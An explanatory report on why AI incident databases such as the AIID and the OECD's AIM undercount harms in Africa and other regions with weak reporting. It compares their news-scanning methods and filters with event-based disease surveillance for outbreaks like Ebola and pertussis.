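# Detecting AI incidents in regions with weak reporting infrastructure

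## AI incidents, formal reporting and event-based surveillance

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system leads to harm. Several public databases collect such events, mostly from news reports. Few of their entries come from Africa or other regions where people who suffer harm have no established place to report it. Health agencies have long faced much the same problem with epidemics in areas with few clinics and laboratories. They responded partly with event-based surveillance, the organised searching of news, rumours and community reports for signs of an outbreak. A similar approach might help find, check and count AI incidents that no international newspaper covers.

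Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a hypothetical harm that would probably never reach a database. A lender in a non-English-speaking country assesses applicants with a model that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. The harm is real but spread thinly across many people. No single borrower can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

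They describe six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise it as a failure of AI. A record must be created, survive and reach a person who reports it. A database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit what the database collects. The credit model's failure is most likely missed at the recognition stage, because refused applicants see only their own refusals and cannot compare them with other people's. Losses multiply across the filters, so if half of the incidents reaching each one passed it (a made-up figure for illustration), fewer than two in a hundred would appear in the database.

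AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes a case from Finland. In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area who wanted to buy building materials online. He had no payment defaults on file, and the company did not look into his income. It relied on a score that an outside service had calculated from factors such as his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. When he asked for reasons, the company first replied that it did not have to give him any.

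He then petitioned the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, which investigated for more than a year and took the case to a tribunal. In April 2018 the tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman also ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to a customer who had complained, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The harm is close to the one in the imagined case, and it is on record because one person complained and a public office could make the company answer. AlgorithmWatch still calls the case little known outside Finland.

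### Definitions and databases

The most widely cited definitions of AI incidents and hazards come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

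Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system plays a part. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, the AI Incident Database (AIID) can record an incident, whereas the OECD's terms would suggest a hazard. The AIID records public allegations and does not judge every one of them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and their own working definition also includes near misses.

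For harms like the postcode model's, whether a definition covers patterns matters more than whether it covers near misses. The OECD's phrase "circumstance or series of events" can include a pattern. The AIID requires an identifiable event or a bounded episode, and its editors classify a study that reports a pattern without individual cases as an "issue". The postcode model would therefore be hard to record as an AIID incident until someone documented an actual refusal.

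Three collections come up again and again in research on AI incidents.

- The AIID takes in reports that contributors submit, and editors decide which of them describe an incident. Its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, as Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, records.
- The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is the OECD's automatic counterpart, in which language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. In autumn 2026 the OECD listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards there.
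- The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is now an open collection independent of government and industry, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It reaches wider than the other two, taking in controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI.

The people who run these collections do not present them as complete. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes its contents as "public incidents", meaning incidents notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover, and the OECD says that AIM probably holds only a subset of what happens. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that all three collections rely on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. In *Strengthening AI Incident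 Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, Iradukunda (2026) found that African countries accounted for about 1.3 per cent of AIM's incidents and 4.2 per cent of the AIID's between February 2020 and July 2026. Iradukunda attributes the gap to harms that never become public. Lower use of AI could also explain some of it, and the shares alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

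### What weak reporting infrastructure consists of

Formal reporting means reports that a law, a regulator or a professional system requires or collects in a set form. There is little of it for AI anywhere. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting duties only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. So Lagos, Dhaka and Toronto all lack a legal duty to report, but Lagos and Dhaka also lack more of the substitutes for one.

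In the postcode model case, the substitutes are complaints, lender records, news coverage and lawsuits. If no public body receives complaints about lenders, a borrower who suspects a problem has nowhere to report it. If the lender keeps no record of how it scored people, an investigator two years later has nothing to examine. Few reporters cover algorithms, so coverage depends on one of them happening to find the story. A lawsuit would leave a public filing, but it costs more than the loan was worth. If a local radio station does carry the story, it may do so in a language that no monitor understands.

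Organisations that know of a failure also have reasons not to report it. India has no comprehensive AI law, and *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) lists organisational hesitancy and a lack of incentives among the barriers to reporting there. INTERPOL (2026) describes Africa's cybercrime laws as fragmented and its police forces' readiness for AI as alarmingly low.

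These gaps vary a good deal within one country, as disease surveillance shows. *Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015* (Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues, 2016) evaluated a 2015 scheme in which village volunteers in nine districts of Sierra Leone reported sickness and deaths that might point to Ebola. Moyamba district produced 3.81 death alerts per 100,000 people per day and Pujehun district 0.64. Both figures fall short of the 4.66 deaths that the evaluators expected, so much of the sixfold difference probably comes from differences in reporting rather than in death rates. It is a fairly safe inference that reports of AI harm would be just as uneven.

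Rich countries have some of the same gaps in reporting. In April 2026, eight years after the Svea Ekonomi ruling, Finland's financial supervisor found that some lenders did not keep creditworthiness documents for the full term of the loan, and that some had never checked their scoring criteria against discrimination law (FIN-FSA, 2026). In the 1,331 incidents involving children, every account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose to American investors, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms, so they can also miss a small lender in a rich country.

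### Two kinds of disease surveillance

Health agencies collect information in two ways. Indicator-based surveillance is the routine counting of defined cases that known institutions report, such as measles cases from each clinic each week. Brazil's *National Guidelines for Public Health Emergency Surveillance* list its uses as spotting outbreaks, judging health programmes, planning services and tracking how common a disease is. In event-based surveillance, agencies collect unstructured reports from anyone, including newspapers, hotlines, teachers and village volunteers, and check them for possible threats.

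Agencies run both because surveillance has two purposes, which the World Health Organization's guidance *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* lists as measuring the burden of disease and detecting events early enough to act. Clinic counts work well for measuring burden because the same institutions count the same thing every week. They are poor at catching a cluster in one village, because its cases are lost in a district total or never reach a clinic. Rumours can reveal the cluster, but they arrive irregularly and can't be used to estimate a rate reliably.

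Routine figures can also be badly wrong. Ethiopia reported no cases of pertussis (whooping cough) from 2000 to 2017, according to Mitiku, Argaw and colleagues (2020) in *Pertussis outbreak in southern Ethiopia*. In Dara Malo, a southern district, officials put third-dose vaccine coverage at 103 per cent in one year and 94.8 per cent in the next. A household survey after an outbreak there found coverage of 40.8 per cent.

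Compared with these systems, the AI databases look like the news-scanning part of event-based surveillance with few of the other parts. There are hardly any routine counts to compare them with, and nobody visits the scene of an incident. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the information that AIM takes from third parties.

### From rumour to response

On 31 August 2018 a resident of Dara Malo reported the death of a six-year-old girl after a long illness with coughing fits, vomiting and a whooping breath. Three other children in the village had died recently, and almost every child there had shown similar symptoms that month. The resident's report is a **signal**, an unchecked report that may indicate an incident. Picking up such a signal is called **detection**.

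**Triage** is the initial sorting that removes duplicates and irrelevant reports. According to *Strengthening event-based surveillance (EBS)*, health workers in Afghanistan check at this stage whether a report could point to a genuine public health event and whether someone has already reported it. For example, a new report of four child deaths in one village would easily pass.

**Verification** establishes whether the reported event happened. The Dara Malo health office assembled a team with a field epidemiologist, a surveillance officer and local health workers. On 1 September, investigators identified a five-year-old at the health centre who had been coughing since 2 August. A search of the district from 4 to 13 September found 471 suspected and probable cases in five villages. Laboratory staff took nose and throat samples and tested them for the bacterium's DNA. By January 2019 the count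 had reached 1,840 cases, including six deaths. Only nine had a positive test, while 454 were classed as probable and 1,377 as suspected, on symptoms alone.

**Risk assessment** means judging how bad the event could become and for whom. Officials can do this before they know the cause, as they did during an outbreak in Panzi, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 5 December 2024, the area had recorded 406 cases of an undiagnosed illness and 31 deaths, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2024). WHO rated the risk as high locally, moderate nationally, and low regionally and globally, ContagionLive (2024) reported. Laboratory work later in December pointed to a mixture of respiratory infections and malaria, made worse by malnutrition, according to the East African Community.

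**Response** is whatever the authorities then do. In Dara Malo, it overlapped with verification. The district asked the region, the national health institute and the WHO for help the day after the first report, and health workers treated the five-year-old with antibiotics. Several offices can also share the work. *Developing monitoring and evaluation tools for event-based surveillance* describes a Vietnamese pilot in which village workers phoned signals in to the commune health station, which triaged them. The district verified them and the province assessed the risk.

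Two numbers describe how well such a system works: sensitivity, the share of true incidents that it detects, and positive predictive value, the share of its signals that turn out to be true. In the Sierra Leone districts, the health ministry knew of 53 confirmed Ebola cases during the study, and the village volunteers had found 16 of them, a sensitivity of 30 per cent. Ratnayake and colleagues calculated a positive predictive value of 6 per cent by dividing the same 16 by the 287 people whose alerts met the definition of a suspected, probable or confirmed case.

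Both figures depend heavily on the denominator. Of the 12,126 alerts the volunteers raised, about one in 760 led to a confirmed case. The 53 cases include only those that some part of the health system had found, so the true sensitivity may be lower than 30 per cent. To calculate sensitivity for AI incidents, a team would first need a comparable list of known incidents, which most places with weak reporting do not have.

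### Where AI harm differs from disease

Mengesha and colleagues liken AI systems to pathogens because both reach populations of unknown size, exposure is hard to measure, and reporting is patchy. This resemblance makes it reasonable to borrow methods from epidemiology, but it does not show that those methods will work, and AI harm differs from disease in ways that could make them fail.

No laboratory test can settle whether AI was involved in an incident. Most of the 1,840 pertussis cases were identified by symptoms, but nine positive samples tied the outbreak to a known bacterium. AIID editors have to judge from documents whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The closest equivalent to a laboratory sample is often the operator's records, which the operator controls. In the Finnish case, an official investigation revealed the decisive fact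 that a Swedish speaker would have got the loan.

Much AI harm is also diffuse, unlike an outbreak. Neighbours who notice when children die in the same month do not notice a slightly higher rate of refused loans. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* makes the same point about emotional dependence on chatbots, which builds up slowly and rarely produces an event that anyone could report. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that harms too diffuse or private for individual reports call for population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Event-based surveillance is therefore far better suited to a deepfake scam with an angry victim than to the postcode model, whose harm it may miss.

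Some of the people who cause AI harm hide what they do. Disease surveillance has a mild version of this problem. Only seven of the 12,126 alerts in Sierra Leone concerned unsafe burials, a tradition that communities guarded closely. Concealment is a greater problem with fraud and cyberattacks, because attackers "declare nothing", as Mengesha and colleagues put it, and their failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams, but the evidence was not good enough to classify either. Such crimes are a large part of the problem in Africa. Using survey data from 36 African countries, INTERPOL links AI to 55 per cent of reported cybercrime and says that victims find the attacks increasingly difficult to detect.

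## Counts from incident databases and why they lean toward rich countries

Few of the incidents in the databases are from Africa, although INTERPOL describes AI-related cybercrime there. More than 1.5 billion people live in Africa, a little under a fifth of the world's population. The continent accounts for 1.3 per cent of AIM's incidents, according to Iradukunda, and 4.2 per cent of the AIID's records. These are about a fourteenth and a quarter of its population share, respectively. Applied to the databases' 2026 totals, the percentages give very roughly 120 to 240 AIM entries and 70 AIID records, most of them about deepfakes, scams and similar harms.

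### Shares by country and region

The best figures for single countries come from the AIAAIC Repository. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) sorted the repository's 905 incidents as of May 2024 by country. The United States had 424, the United Kingdom 59 and China 53, together about 60 per cent of the total. India had 21. Canada, with 18, was the smallest of the seven largest categories, so no country in Latin America, Southeast Asia or Africa had more than 18 under its own name. Nobody seems to have published regional shares for Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia comparable to Iradukunda's for Africa.

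| Collection and date | Place | Share of entries | Share of world population (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, February 2020 to July 2026 | Africa | 1.3% | 18% |
| AIID, February 2020 to July 2026 | Africa | 4.2% | 18% |
| AIAAIC, May 2024 | United States | 46.9% | 4% |
| AIAAIC, May 2024 | United Kingdom | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| AIAAIC, May 2024 | China | 5.9% | 17% |
| AIAAIC, May 2024 | India | 2.3% | 18% |

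The United States had more than eighty times as many AIAAIC entries per person as India. Some of that gap may come from how the repository records countries. Its country field can refer to where an incident originated or where it had its effects, so a Californian app that harms people in Manila might count as American.

Population is also a crude basis for comparison, because countries use AI to very different degrees. Good data on use are scarce, but Mengesha and colleagues cite a statistic that about 18 per cent of ChatGPT users are in the United States. The United States is over-represented in AIAAIC by a factor of more than eleven relative to its share of population, but by a factor of 2.6 relative to its share of ChatGPT users. Differences in use might therefore explain much of the American excess. The comparison is loose, since the two figures are about two years apart and ChatGPT use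 is a poor guide to the use of self-driving cars or facial recognition.

Differences in AI use are a much weaker explanation for why the United Kingdom has more entries than China, which has about twenty times as many people and one of the world's largest AI industries. Language and press freedom are more likely reasons, though the counts alone cannot confirm either.

Entry counts are also a poor way to compare regions, because a wave of fraud across many countries counts once, the same as a single crash in Texas. In September 2025, for example, AIM added OECD's *AI-Driven Phishing Attacks Surge in Latin America, Harming Millions* (2025) as one entry. It relies on the security company Kaspersky, which attributed a rise in phishing across the region, particularly in Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic, to deepfakes and automated messages.

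### How AIM finds and filters news

AIM gets its news from one supplier, Event Registry, a commercial platform that groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". The OECD has described the size of this feed inconsistently. When it launched the monitor, it cited 150,000 news sources worldwide and more than a million stories a day. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which covers the method used until November 2024, reports over 150,000 English articles a day. The OECD's current methodology also reports 150,000 articles a day but doesn't specify the language. Event Registry's *Use the power of AI to turn news content into actionable insights* advertises more than 150,000 sources in over 60 languages.

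These figures are consistent if the sources publish about a million stories a day in all languages, about 150,000 of them in English, and AIM uses the English ones. The article count hasn't changed since the OECD described the articles as English, and nothing in the current methodology suggests a wider feed. AIM therefore probably still relies mainly or wholly on English articles, although the OECD has not said so explicitly. The current methodology also limits AIM to "reputable international news outlets", which would exclude much of the local press in any language.

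A Hausa-language newspaper in Kano, in northern Nigeria, might report that a lender's computer rejects almost every loan applicant from one district. If AIM takes only English articles, it would exclude the story immediately. But Nigeria has a large English-language press, so a national daily could pick the story up.

AIM next retrieves events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". A story about "the lender's computer" may have none of these tags. It might also never become an event, because an event is a cluster of articles and only one English-language paper has covered the story.

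If the story does get a tag, two OpenAI models from 2024 sort it. The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, reads Event Registry's summary and discards events that seem unrelated to any harm. The larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then repeat this process on the full text of each article, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles about the Kano lender report only that its software *could* discriminate, the event is labelled a hazard and isn't included in counts of incidents.

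About 1,000 AI events a day enter this stage. The OECD gives two figures for how many are classified as incidents or hazards, 10 and 30 a day. AIM grew from 14,530 entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them earlier in 2026 to about 18,700 that autumn, so 10 a day looks too low unless the OECD was also adding old cases.

Another model, o3-mini, then writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. It works from the top three articles, each from a different outlet. The ranking depends on an outlet's standing in its own country, so a leading Nigerian newspaper does not have to compete with the *New York Times* on worldwide readership. But this step comes after the filters, so it cannot bring back a story they removed. The model writes the summary only once, when the entry is created, so later findings about the lender's software would not change it.

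Finally, AIM looks for duplicates by comparing the new summary with those already in the database. It uses o3-mini to check whether any of the ten most similar summaries belongs with the new event. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD chose this window to cover the peak of media attention, and it acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events.

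The window creates two problems for cases that emerge slowly. If the first article about the Kano lender does not mention AI but an investigation eight months later does, AIM might record the case late, or miss it if the investigation attracts little coverage. If newspapers keep returning to a case, AIM might record it several times.

Mengesha and colleagues found an example of the second problem when they searched AIM for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. Repeated entries probably inflate the share of rich countries, where lawsuits and follow-up articles can keep a case in the news for years. Nobody appears to have measured this repetition by region.

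Most of the period in Iradukunda's comparison also predates the current method. Until November 2024, a classifier looked for sentences that linked two named entities in an AI incident, such as Tesla and its Autopilot system. On the OECD's own test examples, it found 90 per cent of the sentences that described an incident. The Kano lender's software has no name that a reporter could print, so sentences about it might never have contained the two named entities the classifier needed. The OECD is now applying the current method to its older entries, which should correct their labels but probably will not recover stories that AIM never took in.

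### How the AIID finds cases

The AIID relies on people to submit incidents rather than collecting them from a feed. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and people who gave no name had sent in the other 934. The named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, but a few people submitted far more. In May 2024 Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents then in the database, including 23 per cent submitted by one of them, the editor Daniel Atherton.

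Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found the same pattern in March 2025, when the AIID held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Most contributors had submitted one report, and a handful had submitted hundreds. The most active were current or former AIID editors. Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics drawn from the database.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, correspondence between the AIID and its contributors suggests that most contributors submit incidents they come across in articles, without searching for them. Some also set up keyword alerts or run searches, and some use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. The AIID's coverage therefore depends heavily on what about a hundred people happen to read. In Agarwal and Nene's count, the *Guardian* supplied the most reports, with 143,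 followed by the *Verge*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *Wired*. The next three, *Vice*, Reuters and the BBC, are also American or British.

The Kano story would face fewer automatic obstacles in the AIID. It would need no tag or second article, and editors could attach a report that appeared eight months later. A single reader in Kano could submit it, but that reader would have to know that the database exists. Agarwal and Nene think few people outside the field do. They infer this from the small number of contributors rather than from a survey, but a borrower or local reporter in Kano does seem unlikely to have heard of the database.

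The AIID's editors also look for some incidents themselves. According to Iradukunda, they scan regional sources, including African news outlets and fact-checking services. This may be one reason Africa's share of the AIID is three times its share of AIM.

Pooling the databases does not remove the lean toward rich countries. Mengesha and colleagues think AIM and the AIID draw on largely overlapping sources, and AIM is so much bigger that it dominates any combined set. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of incidents involving children, 1,143 of the 1,331 cases came from AIM and 47 from the AIID.

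### How small losses multiply

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters. The first four are detection, attribution (recognising that AI was involved), recording and disclosure, and they depend mostly on conditions where the harm happens. The last two, capture and scope, depend on the database.

If an American chatbot produces a shocking answer that goes viral and the company issues a statement, the incident passes all six filters almost automatically. Incidents elsewhere may be slightly less likely to pass each filter, and these disadvantages multiply. The table follows 1,000 incidents in each of two imaginary regions. The pass rates are invented, and each applies only to incidents that passed the previous filters.

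| Filter | Pass rate in region A | Pass rate in region B | A divided by B | Left in A | Left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 900 | 600 |
| Attribution | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 720 | 240 |
| Recording | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 648 | 120 |
| Disclosure | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 454 | 36 |
| Capture | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 363 | 11 |
| Scope | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 345 | 10 |

The database records 34 per cent of region A's incidents and 1 per cent of region B's. No single filter differs between the regions by more than a factor of 2.7, but the overall difference is a factor of 34. Region B suffers half of all the harm but supplies about 3 per cent of the records, a share between Africa's shares of AIM and the AIID. The rates are invented, so this similarity is not evidence that Africa's real losses look like region B's. The example does show that moderate differences at several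 filters can combine to make a database very lopsided.

The example also shows how much a database could achieve alone. If it searched region B as thoroughly as region A, raising the capture rate from 0.3 to 0.8, it would hold 27 of B's incidents instead of 10. If capture stayed at 0.3 and the first four rates rose to region A's levels, it would hold 129. The second figure is probably too high, because the extra incidents found through better detection are likely to be less prominent, so a smaller share of them would pass the later filters.

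### Which explanations the counts can separate

Africa's small share has four possible explanations: people there may use less AI, fewer of the harms may become public, the databases may search African sources less thoroughly, or their definitions may exclude harms that are common there. Several of these could be true at once.

The counts cannot separate the first two. Region B's 10 records could come from 1,000 incidents with a pass rate of 1 per cent, or from 30 incidents with region A's pass rate of 34 per cent. Telling these cases apart requires outside information about exposure or reporting, which later methods are designed to supply.

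Low AI use may not fully explain the low counts. People can be harmed by AI without using it. Iradukunda points out that attackers outside Africa can use AI against targets there, in which case local use is a poor measure of exposure. Iradukunda also cites research which found that models behave less safely in languages with little training data, many of them African, so each use might carry more risk. That research is about how models behave and does not count harm, so it supports this possibility but does not establish it.

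The evidence for underreporting is mostly indirect. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) found that the number of incidents in AIM was rising while their share of all the AI-related news events AIM detected remained stable. AIM's totals therefore seem to follow the volume of AI news closely. If the same is true across countries, a country whose press writes little about AI, or whose press is not in the feed, will have few recorded incidents regardless of how many occur there.

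Newspapers also differ in which harms they cover. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify the negative effects of AI described in articles from six countries. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 24.2 per cent of the South African articles and 15.5 per cent of the Indian ones. A discriminatory credit model might therefore be more likely to be covered in South Africa than in India, although the gap could also reflect differences in what happened in the two countries. The study covers only English-language outlets, and American outlets supplied 7,893 of the 12,385 articles that described negative effects, even though Allaham and colleagues wanted a geographically diverse sample.

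The kinds of African incidents on record do not settle the matter either. Iradukunda suggests that deepfakes and scams dominate because they are easier to discover than harms inside institutions. That is plausible, since a fake video of a politician is public from the start, unlike a credit score. But scams would also dominate if they were the most common AI harm in Africa, and INTERPOL's figures suggest they are at least very common.

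The counts are more useful for the third explanation. AIM and the AIID cover the same continent over the same months, so both draw on the same amount of AI use, harm and local reporting. The threefold difference between Africa's shares in the two must therefore come from the databases themselves. Their choice of sources could explain it, since the AIID's editors scan African outlets, while AIM probably depends on English articles from international ones.

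Duplicates could also produce this difference. If Africa's true share of AIM's events were 4.2 per cent and each African event had one entry, events elsewhere would need an average of about 3.3 entries each to push Africa's share of entries down to 1.3 per cent. That does not seem far-fetched, given the 77 entries that shrank to three cases. The comparison therefore shows that collection methods matter a good deal, but not how much of the effect comes from the choice of sources.

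A breakdown by country would help to isolate the effect of language. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire are neighbours of similar size and income, but Ghana's press publishes mainly in English and Côte d'Ivoire's in French. If Ghana had several times as many AIM entries, an English-only feed would be the likely cause. Iradukunda's figures are for the whole continent, so they cannot be used to make this comparison.

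Definitions probably matter less for the overall share than for particular harms. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for incidents that affected American workers. AIM had a single relevant category, "workers", which covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and engineers under pressure to build it. In the AIID, Ledford had to search by keyword and read the results, and fewer than half of the roughly 125 matching incidents concerned AI's effects on labour. The difficulty here is mainly in finding cases already in the databases.

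One gap Ledford describes is that the AIID's classification has a field for the data that goes into a system but none for the people who prepare it. Harm to these workers may therefore be hard to find even when somebody has reported it. This could affect poorer countries more, because technology companies have outsourced much of the work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines.

Iradukunda argues that the gap is structural and "not a failure of the databases", because monitoring in Africa is too underdeveloped to bring many harms to light. The invented example fits this view, since most of region B's losses occur before the database is involved. So does a case Iradukunda describes, in which a July 2026 report revealed that the terrorist group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models extensively to plan attacks and design weapons. The group had every reason to hide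 this, and searching the news would not have uncovered it before somebody investigated.

But the difference between AIM and the AIID suggests that the databases' own choices about sources, languages and duplicates change Africa's share by a factor of about three. Those choices are much easier to alter than the conditions that keep a harm private. Adding Hausa newspapers to a feed would catch the Kano story, which a reporter had already found and published, though it would not reveal a credit model that no borrower has recognised as one.

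## What disease surveillance has shown about news scanning and community reports

Health agencies have gathered outbreak reports from newspapers, e-mail lists and villagers for about thirty years, and researchers have evaluated many of these efforts. This evidence is far older and larger than the evidence on AI incidents. It suggests that scanning the news finds many outbreaks before governments report them, but that the news covers rich countries more heavily, much as the AI databases do. Programmes that ask volunteers, teachers and clinicians for reports can reach places the news misses, though they often produce many false alarms.

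### How four news scanners work

ProMED, the oldest of the large systems, started in 1994 as an e-mail list on which infectious disease specialists exchanged news. Part-time expert moderators read reports from subscribers, local media and governments, and decide what to post. In the late 1990s Canada's health department and the WHO automated the search for such reports with the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN). By 2000 it monitored some 600 news wires, newspapers and journals (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, *Rumors of disease in the global village*, 2000).

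HealthMap, which researchers at Boston Children's Hospital launched in 2006, is the closest of the four to AIM. Its software checks online sources every hour and picks out the names of diseases and places. A classifier trained on hand-labelled articles then separates reports of current outbreaks from stories about vaccination campaigns or research. The software groups similar articles, and a human curator corrects its mistakes. In the early years, one analyst made all the corrections.

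The WHO's own system is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which dates from 2017. *The practice of event-based surveillance* (2021) calls it a "system of systems" because it combines feeds from existing scanners with other sources and lets each country or organisation set its own filters. The number of user communities grew from 19 in 2019 to 131 in 2024, according to Fitzner (2025) in *Data for Global Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence*.

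Fitzner also reports that each month, out of 9 million pieces of information, WHO staff scan 60,000 signals, identify about 1,000 as relevant, highlight 40 events and verify 35 new ones. About one in 1,700 scanned signals therefore becomes a verified event. AIM keeps between one in 33 and one in 100 of its AI-related news events, and nobody verifies them. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the WHO wants only new threats to public health, but they show how much human checking a disease agency expects to do before it accepts a news report as true.

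### How quickly outbreaks come to light

In 1997 the WHO set up a team to follow up outbreak reports from any source. Over two years the team sent health officials 246 reports of potentially important outbreaks. Grein and colleagues found that 71 per cent of these had first reached the team through informal sources, such as the media, e-mail groups and charities. Informal sources were the most common first source in every region and for every disease, even for cholera, plague and yellow fever, which were covered by international health rules.

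Only two of the 246 reports turned out to be unfounded. The team chose which reports to follow up from many more that it received, so this result doesn't show how accurate rumours are in general.

The team knew the start date of 134 outbreaks, and the median delay before the first report was 18 days. Official and informal reports took about equally long. Informal sources may still have saved a lot of time on the outbreaks they reported first, but nobody recorded how much later an official report would have come. The delay depended heavily on the disease. It was 13 to 15 days for cholera and haemorrhagic fevers, and more than 50 days for meningococcal disease and acute respiratory illness.

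Informal sources matter less where official channels work well. The WHO's Western Pacific office recorded 2,396 events between 2008 and 2017, and 58 per cent came from official sources.

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) measured delays over a longer period. It covered outbreaks from the WHO's public bulletin, excluding seasonal diseases, single cases and foodborne outbreaks. The researchers used ProMED, GPHIN, HealthMap and web searches to work out when each outbreak began, was discovered and was first reported to the public. For the 347 outbreaks with known start dates, the median delay was 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication.

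Africa accounted for just over half of these outbreaks and had some of the longest delays, with medians of 27 days to discovery and 43 to communication. In the Western Pacific the medians were 5 and 19 days. The African figures have changed little. In an earlier study covering 1996 to 2009, Chan and colleagues found medians of 30 and 43 days, as the journalist Adhiambo reported from Nairobi.

Worldwide, the delay before discovery fell by an estimated 5.5 per cent a year and the delay before communication by 2.5 per cent. It is hard to say how much news scanning contributed, because internet use was spreading at the same time and the SARS epidemic of 2003 had frightened governments into improving their systems. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links shorter delays most strongly to press freedom and internet use, but it also links higher health spending to slightly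 longer delays, so its correlations are weak evidence about causes.

These studies also define "discovery" loosely. It can mean the first laboratory result or just the first patient's visit to a hospital, even if no one there recognised an outbreak.

The public can learn of an outbreak long after it is discovered. Kluberg and colleagues found that in the least democratic countries, the median time was 10 days to discovery and 32.5 days to public communication. In the most democratic countries, the medians were 17 and 23 days. A state that watches its population closely may find an outbreak early and keep quiet about it. A lender or platform that monitors its own models could also find an AI failure early and not disclose it.

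Finding an early news report does not ensure that an outbreak becomes public quickly. In November 2002, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) picked up a Chinese report of an unusual number of emergency visits for acute respiratory illness in Guangdong, an early sign of SARS. The first public reports of the disease came in 2003, more than two months after doctors had discovered the first cases. By then, over 300 people in China had caught it.

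### Outbreak news leans toward rich countries too

HealthMap's developers looked at where its reports came from between October 2006 and July 2007. The United States had 4,351 reports, the United Kingdom 1,018, Canada 880 and China 737. Countries with more media outlets and more internet infrastructure had more reports. Much of Africa and South America had few, although the developers thought new diseases were most likely to emerge there.

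Coverage was equally uneven across diseases. HealthMap's searches of Google News found 733 reports of *E. coli* and 48 of malaria, which kills far more people. The developers concluded that coverage followed the economic and social disruption an outbreak might cause rather than the number of people it made ill or killed.

Some of the skew came from HealthMap's own design. Its score for outbreak activity gave extra weight to WHO reports and less to local media. This is a reasonable guard against false rumours, but it lowers the scores of outbreaks in places where a local newspaper is the only source. AIM's restriction to reputable international outlets has the same drawback to a greater degree.

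Scales, Zelenev and Brownstein (2013), in *Quantifying the effect of media limitations on outbreak data*, analysed three years of English-language alerts from HealthMap's global record. They found that the number of alerts followed the American working calendar, presumably because reporting changed rather than disease. In the Google News feed, alerts fell by 58 per cent on Saturdays and 66 per cent on Sundays compared with Tuesdays. They fell by about a third in the week of American Thanksgiving, but did not drop significantly during the two largest Muslim festivals.

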